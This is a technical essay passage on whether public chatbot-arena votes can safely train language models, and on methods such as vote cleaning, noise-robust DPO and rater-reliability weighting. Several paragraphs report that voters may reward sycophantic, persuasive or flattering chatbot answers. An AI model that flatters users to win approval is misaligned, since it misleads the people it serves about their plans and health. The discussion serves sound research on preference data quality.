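1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 0.54

Voters would therefore choose Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Fable 5.2 only about 54 times in 100. With leads this small, Arena and an independent index can easily rank two models differently. The research group Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.7 slightly above Opus 4.6 on its capabilities index, while Arena's voters ranked Opus 4.6 higher in mid-November, according to IT之家. The two models' uncertainty ranges on Epoch's index overlap almost completely, and only a few points separated them on Arena, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is better.

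One near-tie cannot show whether Karpathy's complaint still holds. Even a clearer disagreement between Arena's text leaderboard and capability indexes would not prove that developers are producing models that are good only at Arena, because the leaderboard measures everyday chat while the indexes focus more on hard problems.

*What is LMArena actually measuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a more worrying reason for high Arena scores, that voters increasingly reward persuasiveness. The post found that several models from 2025 scored higher than a formula based on release date predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,455 against a predicted 1,384, and it also did badly on a test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions. But the post acknowledges that every leading model scored higher than predicted, trustworthy or not, and that Arena had changed its methods, so the formula may have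 stopped working.

Even perfect agreement between Arena and the indexes would not make the votes safe to train on. A more capable model tends to do better on both, so the overall ranking can be right while voters are wrong about a whole class of questions.

### Giving every developer all the data

Large developers have received far more of Arena's data than small ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* led to calls for limits on how much any one company can collect. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed instead that Arena release all of its data.

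He distinguishes training on the test set, which is cheating because the model learns the very questions it will face, from "training on the test task", where it practises the same kind of work. Such practice can be a legitimate way to improve, but it becomes unfair when some developers can do much more of it than others. A cap on new data would let companies keep what they already have, and rich ones could buy more elsewhere. If everyone had all of Arena's data, extra data would give less of an advantage, and a high rank would depend less on privileged access.

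This would probably make the ranking fairer, though companies would still differ in how much they could spend on using the data. It might not help the people who use the models. Suppose 64% of the votes on a medical question favour the wrong answer. If only one developer trains on those votes, a user who asks a rival's chatbot for a second opinion may get the right answer. If every developer trains on them, all the chatbots may make the same mistake, and the leaderboard will not reveal it because voters still prefer the wrong answer.

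Publishing Arena's full record could benefit users indirectly. Outside researchers could search it for fraud and shared errors, which they cannot do with the part Arena publishes now, and academics have few other large collections of real people's preferences. Arena would first have to remove private details from visitors' prompts. Dominguez-Olmedo also hopes that more pressure on the leaderboard would make people ask how much they care who leads it.

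Willison wanted something narrower, a note beside each top model with the number of versions the developer had tested and the other versions' scores. This would help users understand more about why a model ranks where it does, without giving anyone more votes to train on.

### Testing the argument against training

The critics argue that developers should not train on public votes because raters are often wrong, training reproduces their errors, and no correction is good enough.

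There is good evidence that raters are often wrong on questions of fact, and the problem may get worse as models improve. Goedecke asked two models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and could not tell which answer was better, because both were long and agreed on most points but stressed different ones. A rater can spot a weak model's blunders without knowing much about the subject, but needs expertise to find the one false claim in a strong model's answer. On questions of taste, though, it is hard to say what would make a vote wrong.

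Training exaggerates whatever the majority of raters prefers, so it removes scattered mistakes and entrenches shared ones. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer half the time and 66% of votes favour that answer. With β at 0.1, the training objective is highest when the model gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time, which makes it far more reliable than its raters. If only 36% of votes favour the right answer, that figure falls to about 0.3%.

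The claim that no correction is good enough is the hardest to judge. Surge AI maintains that "you can't patch a broken foundation". If the developer has only the votes, Surge is right about shared errors, because no formula can distinguish the votes of a crowd that is 64% fooled from those of a crowd that is 64% correct. A developer that also has expert judgements on a sample of the questions can tell them apart, and may be able to correct some of the damage. Whether the result is good enough then depends on the alternative. A corrected vote may be worse than a doctor's opinion but better than no information about what users find clear.

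The conclusion therefore holds for questions of fact where most raters share an error and the developer has no independent check, but it is too broad as a rule for every vote. A developer could also follow that rule and still release whichever version visitors like best, which would let in some of the same errors.

### Where the user is the authority

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril and votes for one of two answers. She can judge better than any pharmacist whether an explanation was clear to her and whether its tone put her off, but she does not know whether the drugs are safe together. Her single vote mixes the two judgements, and training cannot separate them. A developer can address this by first checking both answers for accuracy and using her vote only if both pass. Her choice then affects how the model explains things, with less risk of changing what it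 claims.

Votes have limits even on matters of taste, where no vote is wrong. Training exaggerates the majority's preference, so if 60% of people like emojis and 40% don't, the model could end up using them in nearly every answer and annoying the 40%. A setting that lets each user choose would serve both groups better than training on the majority's taste.

Flattery is the most difficult case. A vote for a flattering answer is good evidence that the person enjoyed it, but poor evidence that it helped them. After reading the answers that had won votes for Llama 4 Maverick, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* whether people might prefer sycophancy and long, padded replies. Perhaps many do in the moment, but people who ask whether their business plan is sound usually want to know the answer. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues also found that participants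 gave higher ratings to sycophantic chatbots that made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

Surge would go further and leave taste to experts too. It points out that a high-school student might admire prose that crams four metaphors into five sentences. An expert's view is useful to someone who wants to write well, but a person who asks for a birthday poem and likes the result has what they wanted.

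The table applies these distinctions to common kinds of question. It assumes that the developer has already removed the fraud it can find.

| Kind of question | What settles it | Reasonable use of public votes |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and layout | The user's taste | Train with a small weight, on pairs of equally accurate answers; offer a setting where tastes differ |
| Poems, names and gift ideas | The user's taste, which varies widely | Train with a small weight, and check that the model's answers stay varied |
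| Code and calculations | Running the code or checking the result | Choose only among answers that pass |
| Facts and citations that anyone could look up | The source | Keep the prompts and have someone check the answers |
| Medicine, law and major financial decisions | Expert review | Keep only the prompts |
| Opinions on the user's own work, plans or conduct | An independent reader, or the user's later judgement | Keep only the prompts |
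| Requests that a model should refuse | The developer's safety rules | None in training; use the prompts to test refusals |

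## Filtering out or discounting doubtful votes

Some public votes will be careless, even if a developer uses them only on matters that users can judge. The developer often knows too little about the raters to tell whose votes to trust, but it can still delete doubtful votes before training or change the training formula so that wrong votes do less harm.

*RE-PO*, which proposes a more robust method, points out that standard training treats all votes as equally reliable. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of wrong or ambiguous preferences at 20% to 40%. It also cites a study in which 10% more noise could cut the win rate of a DPO-trained model by 30%.

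### Cleaning the votes before training

A developer can look for doubtful votes by having an AI judge score both answers. If the losing answer gets the higher score, the developer removes the pair or flips the vote. A committee of reward models can do the same job by majority. It is also possible to manage without an outside judge, by training reward models on the very votes that need cleaning and calculating each pair's reward gap:

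reward gap = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

A negative gap means that this vote goes against the pattern across all the votes. The developer drops the pairs with the lowest gaps.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight rely on an AI judge or reward models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping only the 6,000 most complex or most varied prompts, or measuring how much a prompt helps a language model predict the answer.

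They applied each method to four datasets: Anthropic-HH (169,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (9,000), both judged by crowdworkers; UltraFeedback (61,000), scored by GPT-4; and PKU-SafeRLHF (81,000), labelled by people and AI together. After each cleaning, they trained Llama3-8B, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO, and scored the results with a separate reward model. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for removing doubtful pairs and the second is for flipping them.

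| Way of finding doubtful pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
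| Lowest reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Prompt's help in predicting the answers, compared | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| Prompt's help in predicting the chosen answer | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on every dataset, raising it from 6.509 to 6.834 on HelpSteer2. But cleaning can also make a model worse. Eight of the 13 methods lowered the average reward on HelpSteer2, and ten lowered it on UltraFeedback.

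Removal beat flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Flipping is riskier because when the judge wrongly rejects a correct vote, removal only loses that vote, while flipping replaces it with a wrong one. Flipping also can't help when the prompt is the problem. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found many bare greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions without any product data. The answers to such prompts were usually generic or made up, so flipping the vote only changes which poor answer the model learns to prefer. Arena prompts such as "hi" produce similar pairs.

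### Why a committee did better than one judge

Suppose 250 of 1,000 votes are wrong and an AI judge is right about 80% of pairs. If the judge removes every vote it disagrees with, it removes 200 of the wrong votes but also 150 of the correct ones, and about 8% of the remaining votes are wrong. If six equally accurate judges make unrelated mistakes, removing the votes that at least four of them reject eliminates about 225 wrong votes and only 13 correct ones, which leaves an error rate of about 3%. Requiring all six to agree would remove only 66 of the wrong votes.

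Yeh and Li give another reason. The committee and GPT-4o disagreed mostly on pairs of similar quality, including pairs where both answers were harmful. They argue that a single judge, forced to choose, keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee gives mixed votes and is more likely to remove them. But six models choosing at random would produce the four rejections needed to remove a pair only 34% of the time, so the committee should remove fewer such pairs than a single judge, unless its members tend to vote the same way.

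Some of the benefit may not come from removing wrong votes. The two methods that select prompts don't use any information about which answer won. They kept only about 4% of the Anthropic-HH data, yet the resulting models scored higher than models trained on uncleaned data or on data cleaned with GPT-4o as judge. This might be due to better prompts or simply to less training. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the 13 methods does that.

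### How far the benchmark's scores can be trusted

Models produced nearly all of these scores. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o and people who checked 50 comparisons on Anthropic-HH. That supports GPT-4o's judgements on one dataset, but a developer can learn little from it about whether people would like the other models better.

The benchmark also gives a "win-tie rate", for which GPT-4o compared how models trained with and without cleaning answered 200 prompts. Ties count as wins for the model trained on cleaned data, so two equally good models would score above 50%. After majority-vote flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward fell by half, yet the win-tie rate was 55%.

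Some conclusions depend on the scorer. When Yeh and Li scored the models with the reward model QRM, all 13 methods, including majority-vote removal, lowered the UltraFeedback score. The committee includes another QRM model, so this scorer is not fully independent of it either. Majority-vote removal still improved the HelpSteer2 score under both alternative scorers, but the gain depended on the base model. The method lowered the HelpSteer2 score for three of the four other base models, while it raised the Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF scores for all five.

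None of the four datasets comes from anonymous visitors to a public platform, who may make different mistakes. Still, the method is cheap enough to try. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could check Anthropic-HH's 160,000 training pairs for about $350, and that the committee needs less than six hours on four high-end GPUs. An expert spending four minutes on each pair would need more than 10,000 hours.

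### Conservative DPO

Deleting a vote is all or nothing. The alternative is to keep every vote and train on it less trustingly. Several versions of DPO do this by changing how training treats the margin h, which is the difference between the scores that DPO gives the two answers:

h = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the margin into σ(h), the predicted chance that the chosen answer wins. For each vote, training then tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

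DPO loss = −ln σ(h)

This loss keeps falling as the margin h grows. Conflicting votes on many similar pairs keep the margin from growing too large. But when a prompt has only one vote, nothing in the pair itself limits the margin, and a large model can memorize a mistaken vote.

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a remedy in 2023 called conservative DPO. It treats each vote as having only a 1 − ε chance of being right, where ε is the flip rate:

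conservative loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(h) − ε ln σ(−h)

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals 1 − ε, which happens when the margin between the two scores is ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε at 0.2, that margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the margin grows larger, training reduces it. A wrong vote still moves the model in the wrong direction, but only to a limited extent.

The same limit holds back correct votes. Suppose 80 of 100 votes favour the careful answer about ibuprofen. Raters' mistakes have already reduced support for the right answer from 100% to 80%, and conservative DPO reduces it again:

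0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The careful answer stays ahead, but by less than if the developer had used ordinary DPO.

### Unbiased DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this extra shrinkage by giving the second term a negative weight:

unbiased loss = −((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)) ln σ(h) + (ε/(1 − 2ε)) ln σ(−h)

With ε at 0.2, the ordinary loss for the recorded vote gets a weight of 1.33, and the loss for the opposite vote gets −0.33. To see why this works, take ten votes, eight correct and two flipped. Let A be the ordinary loss for a correct vote and B the loss for a wrong one. The total is:

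8 × (1.33A − 0.33B) + 2 × (1.33B − 0.33A) = 10A

The terms in B cancel, leaving the loss that ten correct votes would have produced. The developer gets this result without knowing which two votes were wrong.

The cancellation is exact only if the share of flipped votes is exactly ε. In real data that share will be a little higher or lower, and the weights magnify the difference. As ε approaches 0.5, the weights grow without limit because the formula divides by 1 − 2ε. The table's last column comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate that the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

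| Flip rate ε | Best margin, conservative DPO | Weights, unbiased DPO | Votes needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.13 and −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 and −2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 5.5 and −4.5 | 100 times |

A platform with millions of votes might be able to collect 2.8 times as many, but rarely 100 times as many on a narrow topic. Low flip rates also leave a problem when a prompt has only one vote. The unbiased loss for that pair falls towards minus infinity as the margin grows, so training can keep reducing the loss by widening the margin without limit. The mathematical guarantees avoid this by assuming that the model's scores stay within fixed limits.

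In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used an existing sentiment classifier to label the preferred response in each of 10,000 training pairs, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The model's average score from the classifier was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the unbiased version, which matched training on clean data. Applying the correction to a separate reward model raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94, so it can also help outside DPO.

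On Anthropic-HH, where the real flip rate is unknown, the gains were smaller. Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 46% over its starting point with ordinary DPO, 39% with conservative DPO and 51% with unbiased DPO. In PrefCleanBench, however, unbiased DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, even after the best cleaning method. Yeh and Li list a single set of training settings, which may not have suited unbiased DPO.

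### When ordinary DPO is good enough

A developer may not need a special loss. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) found that whether DPO can learn the right preference from data with random flips depends on how clearly the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example it must distinguish. If the separation is clear and there is enough data, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new examples until the flip rate ε gets close to 50%, because the correct votes fit a single simple rule and the random errors don't form a competing one. If the separation is poor, the data needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does for unbiased DPO.

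They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B to accept or reject statements that express a particular disposition. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" than on ones about a "desire to remove safety precautions", because the model's representations of the two groups were further apart for the first disposition. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the groups better and was more robust, while a smaller model did worse on both measures.

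This suggests measuring the distance between the model's average representations of preferred and rejected answers before training, which takes little compute. Where the distance is small, Im and Li recommend a noise-tolerant loss. However, their tasks were much simpler than judging two long chatbot replies, and a model can separate two groups clearly by the wrong feature. For example, if most voters mistakenly favour the longer answer, a clear representation of length makes their mistake easier to learn.

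### Discounting surprising votes

Ordinary training pushes hardest on the votes that the model finds least probable, and mistaken votes are often among them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss that reduces this effect. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, it is:

−ln[(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε σ(−h)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability of the recorded vote if a mistake reverses the true preference with probability ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down the same expression in 2024 but did not use it because its average value differs from the DPO loss on clean votes. Wang and colleagues show that minimising it nevertheless leads to the correct preferences.

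In the earlier example where the careful answer about ibuprofen was 2 points ahead, one mistaken vote cancelled about seven correct ones. Under the new loss, with ε at 0.2, it cancels fewer than three. The more a vote contradicts what the model has learned, the less it counts. This helps if the model has learned the truth, but if it has learned a common mistake, the loss also discounts a pharmacist's vote against that mistake.

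Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets, Anthropic-HH and a set of Reddit summaries, after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the preferences on top of the errors already in the data. GPT-5 compared the trained models' outputs with those of the model before preference training, and the figures are win rates from these comparisons.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | Summaries: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
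|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 |
| Unbiased DPO | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

Conservative DPO was hardly better than doing nothing. The other two losses helped a great deal, and the difference between them was small, but a wrong guess at ε does less damage with the new loss.

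### Weighting parts of an answer

All of these formulas accept or discount a vote as a whole, although a losing answer may contain correct passages and a winning one may contain a false claim. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the rejected answer's token and the chosen answer's token. An unexpectedly probable rejected token suggests that the vote was mistaken, so the method gives that position less weight.

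The adjustment is mild, since the largest possible weight under the published settings is less than twice the smallest. It also matches tokens only by position, so it may compare the tenth word of a warning about kidneys with the tenth word of a greeting. All the weights are above 1, so they strengthen the training signal overall, much as a higher β would, which could account for part of the gain.

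Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions, with 30% of the preferences flipped. Token weighting had a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 64.8% for the strongest competitor, a filtering method called SamS. Unbiased DPO reached 62.1%, conservative DPO 60.5% and ordinary DPO 56.8%. On the newer Qwen3-4B, token weighting and SamS both reached about 54%. On Anthropic-HH, token weighting's lead over SamS grew from 2.6 points with 20% of votes flipped to 5.8 points with 40%.

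According to their theory, the method is also unhelpful early in training, because the model cannot yet distinguish good answers from bad and reducing the weight of suspicious tokens discards more good information than bad. It becomes useful once the model has learned most of the correct preferences and has begun to memorise the remaining mistakes.

### Estimating the flip rate

Most of these losses need a value for ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic-HH and kept 0.1, because the resulting model best predicted votes it had not trained on. Im and Li put the noise in the same dataset at about 25% to 30%. The value that works best in training may therefore differ from how often raters were wrong.

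More seriously, choosing ε this way can favor a setting that reproduces voters' mistakes, because the votes set aside for testing contain the same mistakes as the training votes. An expert audit like the one described earlier gives a better estimate. The developer can then use some of the expert-judged pairs to choose between settings and keep the rest for a final test.

To see what a wrong estimate costs, let q be the share of votes that an answer receives. Both the unbiased loss and Wang and colleagues' loss aim for this corrected share:

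corrected share = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 90% of the votes on a factual question are correct. If ε, the assumed share of wrong votes, is set to 0.1, the corrected share of correct votes is 100%, as it should be. If ε is set to 0.3, the corrected share is an impossible 150%, and unbiased DPO keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart without ever settling. With Wang and colleagues' loss, the share settles at 100% instead. They conclude that a developer who is unsure of ε can safely choose a high value.

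That advice depends on their assumption that every pair has one right answer, which all raters would choose if they made no mistakes. On a question of taste, people may split 70 to 30 without anyone being mistaken. With ε at 0.3, the corrected share is again 100%, and the loss treats the minority's preference as error. The safest setting for facts is therefore a poor one for tone and layout, where public votes are most useful. A developer should set ε separately for facts and taste, or use conservative DPO for taste, since it never exaggerates a majority in this way.

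### Mistakes that depend on the answers

A single value of ε assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. Take the earlier example in which ε averages about 20% but is 64% on a tenth of the questions. On the bad tenth, only 36% of votes favour the right answer. Correcting them with the average flip rate gives:

(0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.27

Support for the right answer falls from 36% to 27%. The correction makes the error worse because it treats the minority's correct votes as noise. Conservative DPO raises support for the right answer to about 42%, which reduces the error but still leaves the wrong answer ahead.

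In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested flips that depend on content. They scored each pair in UltraFeedback on features such as the length of its answers and flipped the pairs with the highest scores. With 40% flipped, the small model Pythia-1B picked the better answer on clean test pairs 52% of the time after ordinary DPO, 54% after conservative DPO and 48% after unbiased DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. In the film-review experiment, the unbiased loss had withstood 40% random flips almost perfectly. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the unbiased loss handles content-dependent flips less well than random ones.

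Im and Li expect their results to hold when the flip rate varies from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of ε. That is reasonable if the mistakes have no pattern, but Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that an average can be misleading when the mistakes are systematic.

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. A small statistical model predicts it from the answers' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them and the size of the DPO margin. They alternate between training this model and the language model. With 40% of pairs flipped, Pythia-1B reached 71% accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B reached 79%. Llama-3.1-8B had reached only 64% to 66% with the three older losses.

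The simulation suited the method, since the flips depended on the kinds of feature that the method uses. With no added flips, its win rate on UltraFeedback was about the same as ordinary DPO's. The length features record the average length of the answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn from them that people make more mistakes on long answers, but not that people favour the longer one. The proof that the method finds the right flip rates assumes that the language model already predicts people's true preferences accurately.

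Wang and colleagues offer a simpler approach, setting ε as high as the flip rate on the worst pair. But their loss works only if ε is below 50%, so it cannot cover a question that 64% of voters get wrong.

### When the AI judge makes the raters' mistake

Removing votes that reward models disagree with can discard the correct ones when most voters are wrong. If 64 of 100 voters choose a confident wrong answer over the correct one, reward models trained on those votes learn to score the wrong answer higher. The 36 correct votes then have negative reward gaps, meaning that the chosen answer scores below the rejected one. Removing them leaves only wrong votes, and because those votes all agree, the data looks cleaner than it did before.

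An outside judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the raters. GPT-4o or a committee of reward models may know more about drug interactions than most visitors, but reward models also learn from ratings, which may favour length and confidence too. The calculation in favour of a committee assumed that its members err independently. If all six share a bias towards confident answers, their agreement on such an answer adds no information. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, which matters most on questions of taste.

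A developer can train the language model to match a reward model's scores instead of deleting votes. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this did about as well as DPO on unbiased preferences and significantly better on biased ones, especially in a cautious version. The developer still needs a reward model that is less biased than the votes.

PrefCleanBench cannot measure how many correct votes a filter deletes, because nobody knows which votes in its datasets are right. Experts can estimate this by judging a random sample of the deleted votes, without knowing that the filter rejected them. If 20% of all votes on a topic are wrong but 70% of the deleted votes are, the filter is working. If 20% of the deleted votes are wrong, the filter does no better than deleting votes at random. If less than 20% are wrong, it is deleting votes that are more accurate than average, and developers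 should not use it on that topic.

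## Weighting raters by reliability

Filters and noise-tolerant losses mostly ignore who cast each vote. If a rater has voted many times, a developer can also use their voting record. A rater's reliability, written η, is the probability that they pick the better answer.

### How much one vote should count

Suppose four raters compare answers A and B. One, who is right 90% of the time, picks A. The other three, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. B wins a simple count by three to one.

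A developer can do better by asking how probable these four votes would be in each case. Assume that A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and that the raters make mistakes independently:

If A is better: 0.9 × 0.4³ = 0.058

If B is better: 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.022

A is therefore better with probability 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.022), or about 0.73.

The same calculation works as a weighted vote. Each vote multiplies the odds by η/(1−η), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

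weight = ln(η / (1 − η))

The 90% rater has a weight of 2.20, and the three 60% raters have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so A wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that this weighting rule is the best possible when the developer knows the raters' true reliabilities.

A rater who flips coins has η = 0.5 and a weight of zero. A rater with η = 0.3 has a weight of −0.85, so their vote for A is evidence for B. By using this negative weight, a developer can optimise against the rater, as Gwern recommended. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that a negative weight amounts to reversing the person's vote, and that such weights are mathematically optimal but can cause problems in practice.

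It is hard to prove that a rater deserves a negative weight. A rater who gets 6 of 20 test questions right seems to have η = 0.3, but someone clicking at random has a 6% chance of scoring that low or lower. In a large crowd, many of the raters with such scores could be random clickers, whose reversed votes are as useless as the originals. A weight of zero is safer unless the rater has answered many test questions.

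The rule also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If the three 60% raters all copied one chatbot, their ratings should count as one, and the probability that A is better rises from 0.73 to 0.86.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

Developers rarely know η in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it when several people judge the same items. They were working on patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. For votes, the method goes like this:

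1. Guess the better answer in each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often they match the guesses.
3. Use those reliabilities to recalculate the probability that each answer is better.
4. Score the raters again, counting a match with an answer that is 70% likely to be better as 0.7 of a correct vote. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara judge the same large set of pairs. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 60%, but the developer doesn't know these rates.

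| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| 3 | 86% | 83% | 61% |
| After many more rounds | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The first round overestimates Cara's reliability, because her own vote helps decide the majority. Later rounds correct this gradually, and Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure". The largest change is for the pairs where Ann disagrees with both other raters. Majority voting counts her as wrong on all of them, but by the end the method gives her a 60% chance of being right, which is the true figure.

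The full method estimates how often each rater says "A", "B" or "tie" when the true answer is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie. This lets it account for someone who calls a tie whenever the choice is hard.

The method needs several votes on the same pair, which paid annotation can supply but public platforms rarely do.

### The crowd version of Bradley–Terry

Raters who never judge the same pair may still judge the same competitors. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, used this overlap to estimate scores and reliabilities together. In their model, called Crowd-BT, the chance that rater k prefers i to j is:

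P = ηₖ × σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) × σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, and setting η to 1 gives the ordinary model. When η is 0.5, the probability is always one half, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. When η is below 0.5, a vote for one competitor counts as evidence for the other. If two competitors are almost level, the probability is close to one half for every rater, so disagreeing about a close call lowers a rater's estimated reliability only slightly.

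Wang and colleagues proposed a loss for noisy preferences that has the same form but uses one flip rate for all raters. A developer can therefore train a reward model with a separate η for each rater. If two answers start with equal scores, a vote from a rater with η = 0.9 pushes the scores apart 0.8 times as strongly as an ordinary vote. The multiplier is 0.2 for η = 0.6 and −0.4 for η = 0.3, where the negative sign means that the vote pushes the scores in the opposite direction.

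Chen and colleagues had 624 people compare the reading difficulty of 491 documents, each making at most 40 judgements. Crowd-BT ordered about 69.8% of the document pairs correctly, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The gain was small, perhaps because most of these raters were already good. In a simulation where raters were right two-thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 80% to 87%.

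Crowd-BT assumes that a rater is as likely to slip on an obvious pair as on a close one. That suits someone who sometimes clicks without reading. An attentive rater who knows little about the subject should do better when the difference is large, and Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a formula that allows for this:

P = σ(β × (sᵢ − sⱼ))

The number β ranges from −1 for a rater who reverses everything, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to 1 for an ideal rater. A rater with a β of 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 88% when it leads by 4.

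On about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, this method reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. The people who compiled the dataset had already removed raters who failed test questions, so few unreliable raters remained. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters until they made up 44% of all raters, the ordinary model became much less accurate, while methods that estimate reliability stayed accurate.

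### Why the votes need an anchor

Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = η₁η₂ + (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)

Reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% produce these agreement rates, but so do 10%, 20% and 40%. In the second case, all three raters usually reject the better answer. Collecting more votes would make the estimated agreement rates more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two cases. The crowd versions of Bradley–Terry have the same ambiguity, because reversing every score and every reliability leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

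A developer needs some information from outside the votes to choose between the two solutions. The easiest option is to assume that most raters are right more often than chance, as anyone who starts from a majority vote already does. A developer can also include some trusted raters, or ask every rater a few gold questions, which are comparisons with known answers.

Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd that was right only a third of the time on average. When they started by assuming that every rater was perfect, Crowd-BT produced a nearly reversed ranking, with only 11% of pairs in the correct order. When they instead set each rater's starting reliability from just five gold questions, accuracy rose to 90%, as high as with a crowd that was right 91% of the time. A consistently wrong rater is very informative once the developer knows to reverse that rater's votes.

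A crowd is rarely wrong about most things. It is more likely to be right in general but wrong about one subject, which a single anchor for the whole dataset won't reveal. If 64% of visitors favour the false claim about ibuprofen, a method that starts from the majority lowers the estimated reliability of every pharmacist who votes against it. A pharmacist who votes mainly on medicines could get an estimate below 50%, and her correct votes would then count for the wrong answer. The anchor therefore has to include questions on the subject where the developer plans to use the weights.

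### Gold questions

A gold question should have an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute, and it should look like the other questions raters answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, find candidates by picking the pairs for which a reward model's preference is most certain. In most of the six human preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty. They suggest having experts check the candidates before use.

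That check matters because a reward model trained on mistaken ratings can assign high confidence to the wrong response. The pairs it scores with the most confidence also tend to be easy, so they mainly test whether raters are paying attention. To find out which raters know about drug interactions, a developer needs questions that a pharmacist has written or verified.

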